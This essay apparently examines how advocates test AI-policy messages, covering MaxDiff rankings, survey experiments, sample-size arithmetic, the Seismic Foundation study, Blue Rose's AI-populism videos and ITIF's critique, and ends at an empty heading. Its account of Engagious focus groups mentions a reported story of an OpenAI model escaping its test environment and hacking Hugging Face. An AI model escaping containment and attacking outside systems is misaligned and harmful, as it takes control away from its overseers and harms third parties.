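If a message is shown 3,500 times and chosen as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times, its score is (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,500, or 0.17. Scores can range from −1 to 1. The example is invented, but the number of showings is realistic, since the Seismic test of 18 AI messages showed each one about 3,540 times (1,063 people, 15 questions, four messages per question). Displayr's *MaxDiff Technical Resources* describes this kind of counting as the most rudimentary analysis and hierarchical Bayes as the current standard. Hierarchical Bayes estimates each person's preferences by combining that person's choices with patterns in the whole sample. Analysts often convert the results to positive scores that add up to 100. Sawtooth Software's *MaxDiff scores* explains that an item with a score of 10 is then twice as preferred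 as an item with a score of 5. This does not mean that it is twice as persuasive.

A message that comes last may still persuade people. In every question, people choose one "best" and one "worst" message, so the scores average zero if all messages appear equally often, and some messages must score below zero however good the whole list is. Suppose three scripts would raise support for a law by 6, 5 and 4 points. Even if people's choices matched those effects perfectly, the third script would come last, though it would still be well worth broadcasting. Similarly, one message would come first even if all 18 put people off.

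A variant called anchored MaxDiff adds a question about whether items meet a fixed threshold, for example whether a message would get the respondent to sign a petition. This gives the scale a meaningful zero, but the results still depend on people's predictions about themselves.

Rankings of themes need more caution than rankings of individual messages. A test may represent "jobs" or "extinction" with only two or three scripts, and one bad script can lower the whole theme's score, as a line about an AI therapist did for the mental health theme in the Seismic test. Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* reports average results for political advertisements by issue, but warns that these averages mostly reflect the quality of the scripts that campaigns happened to test. The top 10% included persuasive advertisements on every issue. Swayable tests advertisements for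 campaigns, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that any topic can win with enough testing, but its warning about averages is sound. A fair comparison of jobs and extinction would need many scripts for each theme, preferably by writers who believe in it.

### Messages people rate highly and messages that change minds

Focus groups, dials and MaxDiff all record some version of perceived effectiveness, which is how convincing people say a message is. A team that picks the top-rated script assumes it will also change the most minds. In a 2018 review, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe tested this assumption on 151 pairs of messages for which earlier studies had measured both perceived and actual effectiveness. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs.

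Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, and O'Keefe found no statistically significant difference from chance. The result was close to significant, since 151 coin tosses would come out at least that lopsided about one time in 15 or 20. But across 35 studies in his review, the average correlation between messages' rank on perceived effectiveness and their rank on actual effectiveness was −0.05, which is effectively zero.

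In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and people's attitudes. They concluded that ratings are useful for planning campaigns. This does not necessarily contradict O'Keefe, because the correlation comes from comparing people, whereas a campaign has to compare messages.

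People's ratings of scripts can correlate strongly with their support for a policy even when the higher-rated script wins less support. In an invented example, worried viewers rate a jobs script 8 out of 10 and an extinction script 7, while relaxed viewers rate them 4 and 3. After the jobs script, 80% of worried viewers and 40% of relaxed viewers support a new law. After the extinction script, 82% and 42% do. The correlation is strong because worried viewers give both scripts higher ratings and are much more likely to support the law, but both groups support the law more after the lower-rated extinction script.

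Ratings would behave like this if they mainly reflected how ready someone already was to agree. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* presents the more favourable view that finding a message convincing is a step towards changing one's mind. In its analysis, data on frightening messages fitted that order better than the reverse. Both processes could be at work, but in neither case would ratings alone show the advertising group which script to buy. The Seismic ranking, like any MaxDiff result, is best read as a shortlist for further testing.

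### Survey experiments

A survey experiment measures how much a message changes people's views. Researchers recruit a sample, ask about background and current views, and randomly assign each person to a message or to a control group. Everyone then answers the same questions, such as whether the government should require safety tests for AI. Because assignment is random, the groups would have given the same answers on average without the message. If 53% of those who saw the message support the tests and 50% of the control group do, the estimated persuasion effect is 3 points.

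The measured effect of a message depends on what the control group sees. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 146 experiments in which the control group watched a public service video on something unrelated, such as smoking or texting while driving. Both groups therefore watched a video, and only its subject differed. A tougher test compares a new message with the one a campaign would have used anyway. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a COVID-19 study, found that all four tested messages strengthened people's intention to follow health guidelines compared with no message, but none consistently beat a standard public health message. A team that had compared them only with no message would have credited their specific wording for an effect that almost any reminder could produce.

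Researchers can usually measure opinions or intentions as the outcome, which is much cheaper than measuring behaviour. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared results within 317 studies and found that the relative strength of different kinds of message was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This supports using opinions to choose between messages, but it doesn't show that 3 points more support in a survey means 3% more people calling their representatives.

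Respondents may also guess what the researcher wants to hear. Someone who is asked "How worried are you about AI?" just after watching a warning about AI may give the expected answer without having changed their mind. Such demand effects are probably worse when a team compares a message with an unrelated video than when it compares two warnings, because respondents would guess the same answer from either warning. Hewitt and colleagues name them as a possible source of error in their own results. To reduce these effects, a team can hide its main question among others on different subjects and withhold the sponsor's name until the end. To check for them, it can tell a random half of the sample what it hopes to find. If that half's answers shift in the hoped-for direction, demand effects may also have influenced the other half's answers.

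People who leave partway through can also bias the comparison. If an extinction video upsets some viewers so much that they close the survey, those who remain are calmer than the control group, and the difference between the groups no longer shows the effect of the video. Hewitt and colleagues were able to recover records of everyone who started for 22 of the experiments from 2020. About 4% left after the video, and only one experiment showed a statistically significant effect of the choice of video on who finished. Those videos were familiar kinds of campaign advertisements, so researchers testing much more disturbing material should count how many people leave their own study.

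### How many people a test needs

Small effects need large samples. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of people in each group, n, as

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions that the team expects. The number 7.85 reflects two conventions. The test will raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no difference, and it will detect a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time (its "power").

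For 50% against 53%, the part in square brackets is about 0.5 and the squared difference is 0.0009, so showing that one script works takes about 4,400 people in each group. Showing that one script works better than another takes more people, because two decent scripts might differ by only one point. The squared difference is then 0.0001, and each group needs about 39,000 people. Hewitt and colleagues put the cost of testing at $2.50 per respondent, so testing one script against a control group costs about $22,000. A test able to detect a one-point difference between two scripts costs about $196,000, which could exceed the advertising group's budget for the advertisement.

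Asking about the same opinion before and after the message reduces the number of people needed, because the analysis can account for much of what people already thought. If the before and after answers have a correlation of 0.8, the team needs 36% as many people, or about 1,600 per group, to detect a 3-point effect. But the first question may reveal what the survey is about or make people stick to their earlier answer.

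### Why the winner usually looks too good

A team that tests many messages and reports the best one will usually exaggerate its effect. Suppose 18 messages each truly move opinion by 2 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, meaning that it is typically off by about that much by chance. Groups of around 1,250 people would give that level of error. Among 18 independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest is on average 1.82 standard deviations above the mean. The apparent winner's estimated effect will therefore average 2 + (1.82 × 2), or about 5.6 points, even though its wording works no better than that of the other 17.

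The calculation assumes the errors are independent. If all 18 messages share one control group the same size as each message group, chance error in that control group raises or lowers every estimate together. The winning message's estimated effect then averages about 4.6 points, still more than double the true effect.

In practice some messages are better than others, so testing does help. If the true effects average 2 points with a standard deviation of 1, the winner of the same test, with independent errors, will appear to move opinion by about 6.1 points but will really move it by about 2.8. That is better than the team would expect from a message picked at random, but the test result is more than twice the true effect. The remedy is to retest the top few messages on new people and report only the second result.

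The COVID-19 researchers retested their sixth message, which appealed to reciprocity, after it did better than the standard message in one experiment. They ran the second test about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions and found no significant advantage. They thought the first result might have been a false positive, but also noted that Americans' opinions about the pandemic might have hardened in the meantime. The message had also come through two earlier rounds in which people rated how persuasive the candidates were, so the team had already tested it more than many campaign scripts are tested.

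### What campaigns' own experiments found

The archive that Hewitt and colleagues analysed is unusually good evidence on how much advertisements differ because it contains every qualifying experiment that Swayable ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in the 2018 and 2020 elections, whatever the result. It covers 617 video advertisements, 51 campaigns and about 500,000 respondents. The table gives the percentage-point effects on voting intention, measured straight after viewing.

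| Elections | People per advertisement | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 479 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 348 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 717 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

(The article's text gives the first standard deviation as 1.5, but its detailed results give 1.42.) The last column shows the researchers' estimate of how much the advertisements really differed, after removing variation due to chance. The differences are small in absolute terms but large relative to the average, since an advertisement one standard deviation above the mean was roughly 50% more persuasive than a typical one.

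The researchers also had assistants record the features of each advertisement, including its tone, its emotional appeal, its use of facts and who spoke in it. They ran 39 tests of whether a feature had the same significant effect in every set of elections for which they had data, and only one found such an effect. Advertisements that pushed harder improved viewers' opinion of the candidate in both sets from 2020, but had no consistent effect on voting intention. The speakers included politicians, women, health workers, Republicans and ordinary people, and none was a reliably better choice from one election to the next.

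None of these experiments had close to 39,000 people per advertisement, but the researchers still conclude that testing is worth the money. Even a noisy test helps a campaign choose better than it would by guessing, and a campaign that must run something doesn't need proof that its choice is the best. In the researchers' simulations, a campaign does best by spending about 10% to 13% of its media budget on making and testing alternatives. Testing gained about 1,600 extra votes for a campaign with $1 million to spend, and about 15,200 for one with $5 million.

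These figures assume that differences between advertisements shrink outside the survey in the same proportion as the effects themselves. The researchers say that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody has tested this assumption. Several of the article's authors also have a financial interest in Swayable. The archive contains only advertisements for or against candidates. Messages about AI policy may differ from each other more than these advertisements do, since people have heard fewer of them, or they may differ less.

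### Testing the message and the messenger together

Comparing speeches that people have already made can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the speaker. Weisburst, of the University of California, Los Angeles, and co-authors explain that this is difficult with political leaders because their position affects what they choose to say. The same problem arises with AI because scientists more often warn about extinction and pastors more often talk about families. If a scientist's warning does well, the cause could be the scientist or the warning.

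A factorial design solves this by pairing every message with every messenger. The advertising group has two scripts and three speakers, so it makes six videos, and it adds a seventh on an unrelated topic for the control group. A computer randomly assigns each respondent to one of the seven. Here is an invented set of results, in points of support gained over the control group.

| | Scientist | Company chief | Pastor | Average |
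|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs script | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.7 |
| Extinction script | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

On average, the scripts are nearly tied and the scientist is the best speaker. But the best video is the pastor reading the jobs script, and a team that tested the scripts with only one speaker, and the speakers with only one script, could easily have missed it. The effect of a script depends on who reads it, which researchers call an interaction.

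The design is efficient for comparing averages but much less so for finding interactions. With 1,500 people per video and 10,500 in all, 4,500 people see each script, which is enough to detect a difference of about 3 points between the scripts. Only 3,000 see each speaker, so a difference between two speakers must be about 3.6 points to be detected. A difference between the pastor's two videos must be about 5 points. Showing that the choice of script matters more for the pastor than for the scientist requires a gap of about 7 points between the script's effect for one speaker and its effect for the other. The invented results would only just reach that threshold, and real effects are usually smaller.

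The speakers should use the same words, setting and length, so that differences in how audiences respond can be attributed to the speaker. But a pastor may sound less natural reading a scientist's sentences about extinction than using his own. One solution is to add a few videos in which the speakers use their own words, and to analyse these separately. The team should also film several pastors, because with only one it would be hard to separate the effect of his being a pastor from the effect of his voice and face.

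### Simulated respondents

Some researchers now replace part of a survey sample with a language model. They give the model a profile, for example a 58-year-old Republican nurse in Ohio, show it a message and ask how that person would answer. Repeating this with many profiles produces data that resemble survey results. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) calls this kind of data silicon responses, digital twins or synthetic responses in its disclosure list, *Items for Immediate Disclosure*.

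Testing scripts with an AI model is appealing because it is cheap. A team could try 500 scripts overnight, drop the confusing ones and spend its money on testing the rest with people. This is a sensible use of the model because a mistake at this stage does little harm, unless the model keeps rejecting the same kind of good script.

Simulated answers are much weaker as evidence of persuasion. The sample-size formula assumes that respondents' errors are independent, so they cancel out as the sample grows. Simulated respondents all come from one model and share its mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that churchgoers laugh at warnings about extinction, simulating 40,000 churchgoers will reproduce that mistake with a small margin of error. The model's answers may also be out of date, because it learned from text written before a cut-off date and opinion about AI has been changing from month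 to month. A developer that has trained its model to talk about AI risk in a particular way may also have affected how the model simulates other people talking about it.

A simulated survey is a forecast of what people would say, so teams can judge it as Broockman and colleagues judged the professionals. The team takes messages that researchers have already tested on people, has the model predict the results and checks whether it ranks the messages correctly. The results must be unpublished, because published ones may be in the model's training data. A model that predicts accurately on taxes or immigration may still be inaccurate on AI, where people's views are newer and less tied to party.

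### What to check in a published test

Campaigns and companies publish test results partly to influence people. A reader who sees a claim that a message about AI "works" can look for the following.

- There should be a control group, which MaxDiff rankings and ratings lack, and the report should say what that group saw.

- The team should have preregistered the test, which means filing a dated plan before collecting data that names the main outcome, the groups to compare and the analysis. If 18 messages have no effect at all and the team tests each separately at the usual 5% level, there is a 60% chance that at least one will look like a success. Adding more outcomes and subgroups makes a false success more likely still. Teams may depart from the plan if they say so, as Hewitt and colleagues did when they excluded inattentive respondents.

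- Some respondents should also have seen an opposing message. Viewers of a warning about AI will sooner or later hear that regulation would hand the lead to China. A review of research on government policies, *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, found that evidence that a policy fails reduced support by about as much as evidence that it works increased it. A script that gains 4 points alone and nothing after a reply is a worse buy than one that gains 2 and keeps them.

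- The team should have questioned people again after a delay of days or weeks. Some messages may start strongly and fade while weaker ones last, in which case an immediate test picks the wrong winner. A second survey that doesn't mention the first also gives people less reason to repeat the answer they thought the researcher wanted.

- The exact wording and the sponsor should be public. AAPOR's list calls for the name of the sponsor and of the original source of funding if it is different, the questions with any earlier text that could influence the answers, the method of recruitment, the dates, the weighting and the number of human respondents. If AI generated any of the responses, the report must say so. Surveys of volunteers should not quote a margin of error unless they explain the statistical model behind it. The list doesn't explicitly ask how many messages the team tried, though, and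 without that number a reader can't tell whether the published winner beat one rival or 17.

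## The case for leading with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues would advise the advertising group to run the jobs script, or a new one about children, even if the group fears extinction most. They argue that officials and lobbyists largely decide issues that voters don't rank highly, and in November 2025 they expected a powerful technology lobby and a sympathetic Trump administration to decide AI policy in the industry's favour. They therefore want campaigns to use whichever worries about AI get people to act, and then to turn the resulting pressure into rules that also guard against catastrophe.

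### Why they expect warnings of extinction to fail

Part of the argument comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they defend themselves by dismissing the reminder and holding more tightly to their existing beliefs. If so, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would catch people's attention but lead them to dismiss the warning.

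People also underestimate exponential growth. In an old legend, a ruler agrees to pay one grain for the first square of a chessboard and double the payment for each square after it, which comes to more than nine quintillion grains for the last square alone. In experiments, even highly educated people who know about this bias make the mistake. Scenarios of AI catastrophe often describe AI systems that build better AI systems at an accelerating rate, so a viewer who imagines steady progress will find the ending far-fetched.

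The remaining obstacle is that nobody has lived through a machine takeover. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and a parent can easily imagine a child confiding in a chatbot. People also judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. The researchers' main example is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose suicide after conversations with a chatbot became news in August 2025. The researchers accept that the coverage may make such deaths seem more common than they are, but recommend using the stories because they get people's attention.

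Their Google search data suggest that Raine's death interested more people in regulation than the 2023 extinction statement did. Searches for "AI suicide" had also jumped in April 2023 and October 2024, when the press covered the deaths of a Belgian man and of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III in Florida, but searches for "AI regulation" did not rise either time. People may search out of curiosity and do nothing more, and the researchers warn that search patterns are volatile and may not predict lasting mobilisation.

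The psychological argument is weaker than the search data. The researchers say they inferred it from research on other topics and have no direct experiments on AI. Some of it also fits their own examples badly. A story about a boy's suicide also reminds people of death, yet people searched for it. The researchers count *The Day After* as a success, which they explain by saying that its audience knew about Hiroshima and many people could remember the Second World War. If that explanation is right, familiarity matters more than whether a message mentions death. The bias about exponential growth should also weaken warnings of mass unemployment, because they depend on much the same rapid progress in AI.

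In two small studies, people responded to the kind of warning that the theory says they will reject. In a pilot study that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that 60% of the attendees at the Harvard event who knew little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. Neither study shows what a thirty-second advertisement would do, because Wilson's readers reported their own change of mind and the people at Harvard had chosen to attend. Both are still some evidence against the researchers' suggestion that much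 of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such a message.

### What 1,063 Americans chose

The researchers ran their MaxDiff test with online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

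Jobs ranked first, children second and weapons of mass destruction third. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so that theme's score depended least on the exact wording.

Age made some difference. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to children and jobs, and those aged 25 to 34 to inequality. Those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health than others did. Children ranked second even among people who had none. Weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract says it did worst "across all demographics".

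The distinction between present harms and future catastrophes doesn't fully explain these results. Mental health is a present harm and did badly, although much of that was due to the message about an AI therapist. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning people chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Weapons of mass destruction are a catastrophe, and they beat both mental health and inequality. The researchers' other explanation, that people prefer tangible dangers to abstract ones, fits the ranking better. It also leaves open whether a tangible story about losing control of AI would have done well.

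With only three messages per theme, the test provides much stronger evidence about those 18 messages than about the themes. Suppose the messages within a theme typically differ by *s* (their standard deviation). If we treat each theme's three messages as a sample of everything a campaign might write on that theme, the difference between two theme averages has a standard error of *s* × √(2/3), or about 0.8*s*. With so few messages, two themes must differ by about 2.3*s* for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual level. Surveying 100,000 people instead of 1,063 would hardly change this, because the uncertainty comes mainly from having so few messages. The researchers acknowledge that they tested few of the possible wordings, but they still conclude that theme matters more than tactic.

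Like any MaxDiff ranking, this one can't show whether the jobs messages made anyone more likely to sign a petition or the extinction messages made anyone less likely to do so.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. These organisations would benefit from a finding that the right campaign can mobilise the public. But the researchers write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last.

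People in the focus groups saw retraining as their own responsibility, which is a harder problem for the jobs script. Scriptwriters might overcome this by naming someone who decides whether people lose their jobs and saying what viewers could demand from that person. The test didn't compare jobs messages that did this with ones that didn't.

### The audiences they would start with

The message test covered only Americans, but the researchers' advice about audiences comes from a larger survey, Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). The survey polled about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Sixty per cent were concerned about AI replacing human relationships, and 57% about it causing mass unemployment. Among parents, 52% would worry if their child made friends with an AI, and about two-thirds would worry if their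 child had a romance with one (69% in the paper, 67% in the foundation's press release).

Jobs, relationships and loss of control worry roughly equal shares of the public, so high concern doesn't explain why jobs and children did so well in the message test. The researchers report that around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and cite this same survey among their sources. The issues seem to differ in how strongly people feel about them, or in whether people can imagine doing anything about them.

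To find the people most likely to act, the researchers asked respondents to place themselves between two opposing statements on each of 15 subjects. Many of the answers overlapped, so they first combined them into a smaller number of scales, a step called principal component analysis. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the public as a set of overlapping clouds of opinion:

p(x) = π₁N(x | μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π₂₀N(x | μ₂₀, Σ₂₀)

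Here x is a person's position on the scales and p(x) is how common that position is. Each π is the share of people in one cloud, and N is a bell-shaped distribution with its centre at μ and a spread given by Σ. The researchers chose 20 clouds using the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = m ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

where m is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, n is the number of people and L measures how well the model fits. Lower is better. With 10,000 people, each extra quantity adds about 9.2 to the score, so another cloud is worth having only if it improves the fit by more than it costs.

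They assigned each person to the most likely of 20 segments, then picked five whose members were more willing to take civic action and also more worried about AI or more exposed to it at work. They recommend starting with two of these five.

"Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are highly educated, often protest, and mostly have mid-level office jobs. They use AI a lot and trust it more than most people do, but they are twice as likely as the average respondent to say AI could soon do almost everything in their job. An Illinois focus group member from this segment complained that rich technology bosses "just see dollar signs".

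"World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million people, are older, richer and socially progressive. They vote, sign petitions and worry about climate change. They think their own jobs are fairly safe but are almost twice as likely as average to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. Sixty per cent say there is too little regulation of AI, more than in any other segment. Fifty-seven per cent worry about AI decisions in warfare, and 54% worry about AI decisions in politics.

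A jobs script suits the Urbanites but may not suit the World Guardians. They worry about society as a whole, and the researchers say they think about existential risk when AI adds to dangers such as war. The message test's results are broken down by demographic group rather than by these segments, so they don't show which message the World Guardians would prefer. This segment also leans left, so a campaign that recruited mainly from it could make AI as partisan as climate change.

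The segments may be less well defined than their names suggest. A person with a 40% chance of belonging to one segment and a 35% chance of belonging to another counts fully as a member of the first. Different questions also produce different groups. Diffusion's *California AI Compass*, for example, divides Californians into five mindsets, including "Market Optimists" (14%) and "Hopeful Regulators" (23%). The segments are useful for deciding where to buy advertisements, but only an experiment would show whether their members respond differently to the same script.

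### Whether worry about jobs leads to rules against catastrophe

For someone worried about extinction, the value of this strategy depends on what happens after people mobilise. Trippenbach and colleagues compare AI with the environment, where separate campaigns about air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually merged into one political cause. They argue that anger about chatbot suicides could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could later use the same measures against catastrophic risks. The researchers call this plausible but not automatic. Reform could stop at age limits for chatbots, and companies could dismiss the campaign as a moral panic.

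Their example is about children, but jobs were the theme that scored highest, and the two lead to rather different laws. The Center for Humane Technology's guide for midterm candidates shows this by listing measures beside each issue. The last column of the table is a judgement about those measures and does not come from the guide.

| Issue | Measures in the guide | Use against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
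| Jobs | Tax breaks for firms that keep workers, retraining, benefits for people who lose work | Very little |
| Harmful products | Treating AI as a product under liability law, a duty of care for developers | Some |
| Children | Design standards, limits on addictive and human-like features, testing for uses such as therapy | Some |
| Powerful systems developed in secret | Mandatory testing before release, independent audits, whistleblower protection | Considerable |

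A law that makes a company pay for harm to a child could also make it more careful about releasing a dangerous system, but a retraining grant could not. The jobs script may therefore attract the most people to the cause that does the least to reduce the risk of extinction, unless it also explains why the same companies need outside testing.

The guide compares AI with cars, which must have working brakes, airbags and seatbelts, and calls for similar standards for the AI that businesses and children use. With this comparison, a candidate can start with children and argue for mandatory testing without first persuading anyone that humanity might die out.

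Evidence on whether ordinary people make this connection is mixed. Californians in Diffusion's research wanted privacy protections, rules against bias, a ban on lawmakers owning stock in companies affected by AI, and a requirement that companies pay to retrain the workers they replace. None of these is aimed at catastrophe. Swedes seem more interested in prevention. In a survey run with Seismic, the Swedish think tank Futurion (2026) found them more worried about AI and unemployment than people in the original five countries. They still prioritized liability for developers, emergency stops and independent evaluation before release over compensation afterwards. That is encouraging for the strategy, but it doesn't show that worry about unemployment caused the preference, since Swedes were just as pessimistic about AI and disinformation.

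Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to testing the whole sequence. It describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with liberal and conservative men and women. The script opened with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to catastrophe, and ended with proposals for government, including federal testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, a "kill switch" and tighter export controls on AI chips.

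In the first round, participants supported the proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This supports Trippenbach and colleagues' argument, because it suggests that campaigners needn't convince people about extinction before asking for such laws. But it also makes the value of opening with jobs less clear. If people support testing anyway, a script has to make them care about it more, which a dial test doesn't measure.

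The second round supports the strategy less. The first script had failed to make catastrophe seem plausible, especially to conservatives. Engagious then added the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made the later warnings believable. In 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues could reasonably argue that people had no real event to connect with losing control of AI. By August 2026, campaigners had one. Jobs and children may still be the better opening, but the case for stopping there is now weaker.

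Between rounds, Engagious also replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and openly acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Without random assignment, Engagious can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the Hugging Face story. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would show different people a jobs script, a children's script, an extinction script or an unrelated video, then ask everyone about both retraining and safety testing.

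### Blue Rose's videos about AI and the economy

Blue Rose Research has experimental evidence on a different outcome, support for Democrats. Its March 2026 slides summarise survey experiments, run from January 2025 to March 2026, on more than 1,000 videos in the style of social media posts and influencers. Blue Rose compared how much videos on each topic increased that support, and reports that "AI-specific populism" did better than the other topics. Populism here means blaming corporations and the rich for economic insecurity and promising to make them pay.

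The slides include the text of one such video. It claims that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years and accuses large corporations of planning to fire everyone and keep the profits. It offers an "American Stability Plan", with a guaranteed new job for anyone replaced by AI, income protection up to $250,000, free high-quality healthcare and a promise that nobody willing to work will lose their home. Corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay for the plan.

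This video presents unemployment as a choice made by particular companies and politicians, so voters have someone to hold responsible. The Seismic focus groups suggest that a jobs message needs to do this, and Blue Rose's polling suggests many Americans are ready to hear it. In March 2026, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, and only 15% said the government should not intervene. People may plan to retrain on their own because nobody has offered them another option.

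But the result doesn't show that talking about AI makes people want safer AI. Viewers may have liked the guaranteed income and healthcare, which could win votes without any mention of AI. Comparing topics also can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of how well each script was written. To find out what AI adds, Blue Rose could show the same plan with the job losses blamed on AI in one version and on foreign competition in another.

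Some evidence suggests that economic populism works in messages that don't mention AI. CWCP's *Kitchen Table Populism Wins* surveyed 6,100 American adults, showing each a Republican message and then asking them to rate Democratic messages from a pool of 13. The populist messages consistently rated highest. This is a tougher test than one with no opposing argument, although the highest-rated message can differ from the most effective one.

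Weekend Reading's *Bringing a Survey to a Gun Fight* objects more broadly to choosing messages this way, because a message can't influence people who never hear it. Respondents in a survey experiment watch the video because they are asked to. Trippenbach and colleagues want to make AI a more prominent issue, so it matters a lot to them whether people would watch or share a video unprompted. Their rough search data may be more informative about that than Blue Rose's experiments.

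### ITIF's criticism of the Blue Rose research

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours innovation as a route to growth, objected to nearly everything in the slides. Its *Polling as Propaganda* argues that Blue Rose presented a Democratic messaging exercise as a neutral account of public opinion. The last slide supports that description, since the outcome it reports is support for Democrats.

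ITIF is also right about one of the main questions. Blue Rose asked whether the government should prioritise helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits, or incentives for those companies to keep innovating, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Fifty-eight per cent chose the workers and 20% the companies. People who think innovation will eventually help workers had no suitable answer. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* used the question as evidence that the case for trickle-down economics had largely collapsed, but a question without that option can't show this.

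Blue Rose's claim that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat also has little direct support. The published questions ask about affordability and about AI, but not whether people connect the two. ITIF suspects the real grievance is prices and wages, and nothing in the slides rules that out.

Other parts of the criticism are weaker. ITIF says the poll showed respondents emotional language about a rigged economy before measuring their views, but most of the phrases it objects to are Blue Rose's commentary on the slides. Blue Rose did ask in December 2025 whether America is rigged for the elite or mostly fair, and 64% chose rigged. But the questions about jobs and AI came from a separate survey in March 2026, so the December question can't have influenced those answers.

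ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of burying its most balanced result, that 44% are optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic, while leading with the 69% who think an AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful. The same slide shows both results and a third that ITIF doesn't mention, that 18% are optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39% pessimistic.

The most serious charge concerns the claim that 75% of jobs will disappear in five years. ITIF says that the figure has no credible basis, that mainstream economic estimates are nowhere near it, and that Blue Rose was "optimizing disinformation" by testing the video. The slides give no source for the projection. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, did sign a statement that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years and could transform the economy, according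 to Guggenheim in *AI & Tech Brief*. But that is a warning about what might happen, and it doesn't support the 75% forecast.

A campaign should therefore not copy that script, however well it performed. Blue Rose measured each video as a whole, so its results don't show how much the false precision helped. If other AI videos in the collection made similar claims, some of the topic's apparent advantage may have come from exaggeration. Blue Rose could check by retesting the video with an accurate statement about job losses in place of the 75% figure.

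The criticism doesn't show that Blue Rose's wording created people's worry about jobs. ITIF itself writes that the anxieties are real and deserve serious attention, and YouGov and ABC News asked different questions and found that majorities expect large job losses.

The dispute also shows how far a debate about jobs can stay from the risk of catastrophe. ITIF wants governments to get much better at helping displaced workers find new jobs, and Blue Rose's respondents preferred new jobs (54%) to direct payments (17%). Blue Rose later asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world where machines do almost all paid work. The main finding, according to Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, was that they wanted the gains shared broadly and equally. Blue Rose tells politicians that conversations about AI timelines and regulation miss the point for voters, but Trippenbach and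 colleagues need those voters to end up supporting regulation.

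## The case for stating the risk of extinction plainly

Some campaigners would tell the advertising group to run the extinction script. They think that AI much more capable than people would probably kill everyone, and that governments must stop companies from building it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants a worldwide halt to developing the most advanced AI. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies lawmakers in Britain and several other countries, wants an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. PauseAI, a protest movement, asks for a treaty between the United States and China to halt frontier AI, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*. The Existential Risk Observatory tries to raise public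 awareness of existential risks and has tested whether news coverage does so.

Soares's idea of speaking plainly is about content. He accepts that an arrogant or overconfident tone can annoy people, so the scientist could read the script calmly, as long as it said what the group believes.

### Hidden concerns and lost trust

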